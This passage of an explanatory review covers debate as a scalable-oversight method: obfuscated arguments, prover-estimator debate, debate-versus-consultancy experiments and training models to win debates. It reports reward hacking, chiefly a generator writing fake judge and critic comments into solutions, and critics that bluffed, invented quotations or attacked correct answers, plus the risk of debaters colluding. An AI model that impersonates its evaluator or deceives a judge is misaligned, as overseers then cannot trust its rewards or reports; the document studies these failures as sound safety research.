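These rules didn't solve what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can still build an argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither can find the error.

A quick test can show that a very large number, the product of two primes, isn't prime without revealing a factor. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and says that neither contains one. The honest debater knows that the number isn't prime but can't tell which range to dispute without factoring it, which may be practically impossible. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because the honest debater has to guess each time.

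Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, who could learn that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. But they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions in their experiments. The judge sees a long argument. One debater says every step is probably right, and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere. A complicated honest argument can look the same. Checking steps at random helps little, because the judge would have to check 950 of 1,000 steps to have a 95% chance of finding a single wrong one.

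This also undermines the complexity result. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which resembles NP except that the judge may use random choices to check proofs. In this analogy, debate loses most of its advantage over direct judging.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that nobody has to locate the flaw. The original proof contained an error, and the version of July 2026 works as follows:

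1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward if a random draw from this probability matches her answer.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob assigns a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims.
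4. A random draw from these probabilities determines whether the main claim counts as true. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, Alice gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, Alice loses in the same proportion.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the steps from 2 onwards repeat with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, human judgment replaces the random draw.

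Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. Neither debater knows which one, so Bob gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, the error is 0.1 in her favour nine times out of ten and 0.9 against her one time in ten. On average, Alice gains nothing, so Bob loses nothing, because his payoff is always the negative of hers. Under the earlier rules, Bob would have had to pick the range containing the factor, and he would have been wrong nine times out of ten.

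Bob could use the same vagueness against a true claim by slightly doubting every subclaim. The protocol therefore needs honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

For example, suppose we conclude that most of 12 studies found a drug effective, because 8 of them did. Overturning any two of those 8 findings removes the majority. If the two are chosen at random, each finding has only a 25% chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4. A proof with 12 necessary steps is less stable, because an error in any one step breaks it. If that step is chosen at random, each step has only a 1/12 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 12.

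Training takes more debates when stability is lower. With d levels of subclaims, a useful training signal takes on the order of ρᵈ debates. For three levels, that is 64 debates if ρ is 4 and 1,728 if ρ is 12. Picking one of 12 subclaims at random at each level would also find a single flaw about once in 1,728 debates, so the protocol is no more efficient than random choice for such a proof.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice gains on average if the argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim. They also prove that a dishonest Alice can't gain much on average, even with an unstable argument, as long as Bob can use somewhat more computing power. So when no stable argument exists, the protocol tends to err by rejecting true answers rather than accepting false ones.

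Unlike in ordinary debate, the average payoff also shows whether training has worked, because Alice's payoff stays above a known threshold only if her answers are mostly correct. The human verdict in the last round ties Bob's probabilities to something other than Alice's case.

Some practical obstacles remain. The proof's bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims, so going from 2 subclaims to 12 multiplies the bound by more than a billion. The proof also shows only that a good strategy exists for Bob, and constructing it by the proof's method would require already knowing the true answers.

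Barnes made a broader objection in 2025, in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement of the protocol. Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but accepting the honest ones is still hard. The stability condition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step.

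The corrected definition is less strict, since it allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ. But the 12-step proof shows that the harm from allowing this growth can cancel the benefit, so the objection still applies to long chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use their protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Barnes also thought that the honest debaters in the earlier experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

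### Debate against consultancy

The experiments that follow instructed fixed models to argue, so they don't show what happens when models are trained to win. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer before the judge. Researchers often assign the consultant the wrong answer on half of the questions.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories with two possible answers. The debaters and consultants could read the story. The judges couldn't, but a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. Accuracy was:

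| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one that another model rated most convincing. This lowered the judge's accuracy when the models acted as consultants but raised it when they debated.

Subtraction explains part of this. Suppose a case's persuasiveness is the speaker's skill plus 0.5 if the case is true, or minus 0.5 if it is false. A judge of a consultancy accepts the case with probability σ(persuasiveness), and a judge of a debate compares two speakers with equal skill:

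| Skill | True case accepted | False case accepted | Accuracy, consultancy | Accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 62% | 73% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 55% | 73% |
| 4 | 99% | 97% | 51% | 73% |

The two debaters' persuasive skill cancels out in debate, but in consultancy, greater skill eventually makes the judge accept whatever the consultant argues. Cancellation alone would keep the judge's accuracy in debate constant, but Khan and colleagues found that it rose. Arguing for the correct answer also gave more persuasive models a larger advantage. This directly supports Irving and colleagues' central claim, at least for questions that a genuine quotation can settle.

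*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced the consultancy baseline. It warns that on harder questions, both debaters' best arguments might be too complex for the judge, leading to a stalemate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in the 2023 study's human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

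### When the judge can see everything

A debater who quotes from a story the judge can't see gives the judge new evidence. If the judge has already seen all the evidence, the debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When the judge couldn't see the source text, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but it did worse than showing the judge the text. On the other tasks, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone.

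Kenton and colleagues suggest their judge models had more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, so better training might improve the results. They also warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* proposes a different metric, the agent score difference, which measures how strongly a protocol favours truth-telling over deception.

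In a fairer version of the test, the consultant chose which answer to defend. The judge was equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong, so rewarding the consultant for the judge's approval could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. When a debater chose an answer and an opponent argued for the other one, the judge did slightly worse than with a consultant if the choice was right, but much better if it was wrong.

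People may benefit from debate more than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no hidden source text. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above chance, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

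Among AI judges that received no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had groups of judges discuss their verdicts. In groups of similar judges, outnumbered judges changed their minds more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In diverse groups, they changed their minds more often when they were wrong, so whether the correct answer has an advantage may depend on who is judging.

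### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that predict when debate will help. One copy of a model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy acted as a critic who could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the proposer chose its own answer and defended it without a critic.

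They measured the judge with macro-F1, which combines performance on correct and incorrect solutions so that a judge can't score well by always giving the same verdict. They also checked how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict:

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
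| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge but remained statistically clear. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the bottom two rows, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic said. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

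Where debate helped, it lowered the rate at which judges accepted incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the rate at which they rejected correct ones. This matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards bad reasoning. On the programming problems, judges still did worse than with debate when a second independent consultant replaced the critic, so the benefit didn't come just from using more computation.

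Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects from each other or from the models' general ability. In an earlier test with smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini as the debater and GPT-5-nano as the judge, Elasky and Nakasako found no meaningful benefit from debate.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairs, removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and both could win. The gains therefore show that a judge benefits from a second opinion better than its own, but they don't show that the zero-sum payoff helps.

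## Training models to win debates

When a judge's verdicts set the reward, a model can learn anything that wins, including ways of fooling the judge. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gains reward by exploiting errors in how its work is measured. Debate training adds an opponent that benefits from exposing such tricks, but the opponent can also learn to fool the judge.

### An early gain from training debaters

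In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories. Each debater defended an assigned answer and could quote from the story, which the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the team had fine-tuned on human verdicts.

At each turn, the method samples two speeches for the same side and plays out the rest of the debate from each. A speech's reward r is the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. The model is then trained with a variant of DPO that uses the size of the difference between the two rewards. If the speeches earn 0.8 and 0.6, the model should prefer the first with probability σ(7 × 0.2), or about 80%. The loss is lowest when the margin βh is 1.4, whereas plain DPO would keep widening it. A small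 supervised term acts as an anchor by raising the probability of the better speech.

The trained model won 67% of debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this stage. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although nobody rewarded the debaters for making the judge accurate. Training consultants also made them more convincing, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

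Training led debaters to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants mostly repeated quotations they had already used. An untrained GPT-4o judge largely agreed with the first judge about which debaters were the most persuasive (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed much less about consultants (0.51), probably because the consultants had learned some quirks of the first judge. Rebuttals contributed little, since the judge was just as accurate when each debater spoke only once.

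### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a test on mathematics problems, where the judge can see everything except the debaters' private reasoning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. Each debate has four steps:

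1. The model, acting as generator, reads a competition-style problem and writes a solution.
2. The same model, acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges eight times whether the generator's final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward r is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.

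Training improves the model in both roles but never changes the judge. On its own, the judge solves 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. The team used the true answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where they served as the reward:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
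| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The two-point gain is small and comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

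Accuracy after the peak matters more because people would use debate on tasks without known answers, where they couldn't tell when to stop training. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but fell with the judge alone even as the reward kept rising.

To track the judge's reliability, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict matches the truth and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to it. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the generator learns to make wrong ones look convincing:

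| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| After | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

The reward rises by 0.22 even though the generator doesn't solve more problems. In the experiment, the correlation fell steadily with the judge alone but lasted much longer under debate.

When trained without a critic, the generator learned to write fake comments from the judge or an opponent into its solutions. In one wrong solution, a fake critic found no flaws and a fake judge praised the clean logic, and the real judge accepted it. About 90% of solutions contained fake comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The real judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Late in debate training, the generator still took unjustified shortcuts but didn't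 impersonate the judge or an opponent.

The generator also trained more slowly under debate, because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable and only about half of each batch trained the generator. The runs without a critic differed from one another only in their random seed, so some of the delay in reward hacking could come from slower training.

A steady win rate can't show whether learning has stopped, because both players might be improving equally. The team therefore matched each role against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The generator improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%. The team found no clear sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies.

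### Why an opponent can limit reward hacking

In a blog post that shares its title with the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something counteracts this. A critic can counteract it because the critic changes along with the generator.

A small example shows how, and when this fails. Suppose the judge accepts a solution with probability σ(q + g − c). Here q is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, g is the strength of the generator's tricks, and c is the strength of the critic's:

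| g | c | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Gain from being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 4 | 0 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| 4 | 4 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 4 | 8 | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

The last column shows the generator's incentive to solve the problem. Equally strong tricks cancel out, as persuasive skill did in the comparison of debate with consultancy. But too strong a critic destroys the incentive, because the judge then rejects nearly everything. Debate between evenly matched players keeps the judge in a range where correctness still affects the verdict, but it doesn't discourage trickery, because each player would still gain from better tricks.

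Something has to counteract the tricks because they transfer so easily between problems. A comment impersonating the judge can work on any problem, while a mathematical method works only on some. When the model was rewarded for matching the true answers, it did much better on training problems than on held-out ones. The gap in reward was much smaller when a judge assigned the reward, so whatever pleased the judge generalized more readily than mathematical skill did.

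Kenton and colleagues also told the generator to give convincing wrong answers. It obeyed at first, though it sometimes revealed the instruction, as in "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then restored accuracy to about its usual peak, with or without a critic. This is a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive might be harder to change than one following an instruction. The reward also overrode good instructions. The usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end.

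### How the critic fools the judge

In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the generator's accuracy collapsed, as the last row of the example would suggest. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the generator's accuracy stayed stable.

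The team thinks debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless someone restricts them. One reason is that the critic moves second, so it can tailor its attack to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that withstands any attack. A word limit reduces this advantage, but it may also leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

The critic did learn some useful behaviour. In one debate, the generator calculated a minimum from a value that the variables could not produce. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge ruled against the solution. In another, the critic objected to how a correct solution handled a special case, but the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

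The judge was easier to fool when the team turned off its private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply made this weaker judge more reliable, and accuracy came close to that of debate with the ordinary judge. But the generator used its reply to accuse the critic in bold type and capital letters. Preliminary runs with the ordinary judge showed no benefit from a reply.

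Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't regard a lying critic as a failure in itself. People would keep only the generator's first answer and discard the critique, so the critic can argue for one side, as a lawyer does. This is reasonable as long as correct solutions still receive clearly more reward than wrong ones. Both players also have to try to win, and models that were already misaligned could instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

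Honest persuasion was hard to learn. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and used true answers to train the critic. When they rewarded the critic for judging each solution correctly, it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The critic could learn to recognize errors, but the judge may have been too inconsistent or too resistant to persuasion to reward it for explaining them.

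### Judges that compare two solutions

Comparisons often give more reliable judgments than separate scores, and Arnesen and colleagues found the same when they varied what the judge saw:

| Material for the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Arguments for one answer | 68% |
| Arguments for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| Arguments for both answers together, written independently | 75% |
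| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage here comes from the judge seeing both sides together, so Kenton and colleagues had good reason to try comparison as a simpler way to protect the judge. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with a wrong one.

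Instead, the model hacked this judge faster than it hacked a judge that assessed a single solution, with the same total number of judgments for each. Comparison trained the model more efficiently to produce what the judge favored, but the judge's decisions depended on more than correctness. The test was preliminary and had no held-out problems, so it can't show how well the tricks carried over to new ones.

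The free level is one possible explanation. If each solution has a 70% chance of being correct, two independent attempts are both right or both wrong 58% of the time. The true share is probably higher, since some problems are much harder than others. In these pairs, correctness can't decide the winner, so training rewards something else, such as a confident tone. A judge that assesses solutions one at a time can accept both or reject both. The judge in the main debate experiment also answers an absolute question, whether the final answer is correct, even though the two players' rewards always add up to one.

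This also helps reconcile the two results. Every question in Arnesen and colleagues' test had one right answer and one wrong one, so the judge could always choose between them on correctness. Their consultants had also trained to win when the judge saw only one side, so they hadn't learned tricks for winning a comparison. A judge can be more accurate when comparing existing answers and still be easier to exploit once a model trains against it.

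### Does the critic need training?

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this by selecting answers instead of training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. A weaker model then estimated the probability that each solution was correct. Choosing the highest-rated of ten solutions imitates part of the effect of training, and the team could select solutions and critiques separately.

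The main tests used 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. On the programming problems, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval lowered their accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this, but selecting the critiques most damaging to the solution added almost nothing on any task. Replies from the solution's author improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs. Letting the model think longer before answering worked better than debate on the proofs but worse on the other two tasks.

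With so few questions, a small benefit from stronger critiques could easily go unnoticed. They did seem to help on half of the ten programming problems, mainly when the critic calculated a counterexample. But a counterexample can persuade the judge even when it is miscalculated. In one case, a program's formula for the average length of a random walk gave 6 steps for a walk that starts in the middle of a three-point line and has to visit both ends. The critic claimed that the right number was 4, and the judge's probability that the program was correct fell to zero. The critic was right that the program was wrong, but the right number is 5, since the walk takes one step to reach an end and four more on average to reach the other.

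Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that critics not trained alongside the generator helped no more than having no critic. The two results are compatible if a fixed critic can handle the tricks a model already uses but not those it learns during training. Selection only chooses among answers the original model would already write. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that stronger critics might matter only once the generator has learned to exploit the debate.

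An experiment based on Irving and colleagues' digit game raises a further doubt about how the opponent helps. A judge identified pictures from 4 of 36 squares, which the players chose. The experimenters weakened perfect players to varying degrees with quantilizers, which choose at random among a player's best few moves instead of always taking the best one. Going from random to perfect play lowered the judge's accuracy with a lone consultant by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images, while accuracy under debate stayed roughly level.

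However, debate was never more than 2.9 points better than averaging the judge's verdicts over random squares. When the experimenters trained the judges on the games themselves, debate no longer clearly beat consultancy. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping the other player away from rare selections that fool the judge, and hardly at all by settling questions that the judge couldn't answer alone.

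### Small models that barely learned

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debate, the protocol meant to handle arguments with a hidden flaw. The debates were about long stories, and a stronger model checked the last subclaim, so there was no judge to persuade.

Neither player improved much. With the smallest model, the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative and the estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model after training, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50%.

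Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't carry over to gradient-based training, and their abstract describes strategies that exploit the estimator. But their measurements suggest that the prover hardly learned anything. Its KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, and it received only about 20 updates in 100 iterations. The estimator was also trained on a target objective instead of the zero-sum game. It minimized (p − y)², where p is its probability and y is the checker's label, 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. The experiment is good evidence that small models struggle with this protocol, but it can't show how the game's incentives would affect players that did learn.

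### Why the results differ

Another 2026 experiment used almost the same design as Google DeepMind's but had a less reassuring result. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a standard set of math problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. Debate raised the generator's accuracy more than the judge alone did, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In a longer version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

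The generator learns from differences in reward, so accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it makes many mistakes, but correct solutions still receive more reward on average. In Google DeepMind's runs without a word limit, this difference probably became too small to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions to them, which left less mathematics for either player to learn. To make the task harder, the other team limited the model's responses to 768 tokens. The critic could also write more than Google DeepMind's critic could, and in the longer version it went last. When a copy of the Qwen model served as the judge, debate no longer had a clear advantage over the judge alone, and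 the critic still learned to attack correct solutions, though more slowly. That suggests the rules of the game matter as well as the judge's ability. But each of these results comes from a single run.

The scale of training probably explains why Guan and Hou's players learned neither good arguments nor effective tricks. It can't explain the other differences, because Arnesen and colleagues got a positive result with an 8-billion-parameter model. Their task was easier to judge, since the debaters could settle many questions with a genuine quotation. In mathematics, a judge who spots a flaw in the reasoning may still have to solve the problem to know whether the final answer is right.

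These experiments differ in several ways, so we can't tell from them how much each factor contributes. All of their tasks have known answers, which let the researchers tell when a judge was failing. For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest checking the results with a more powerful judge that isn't used in training.
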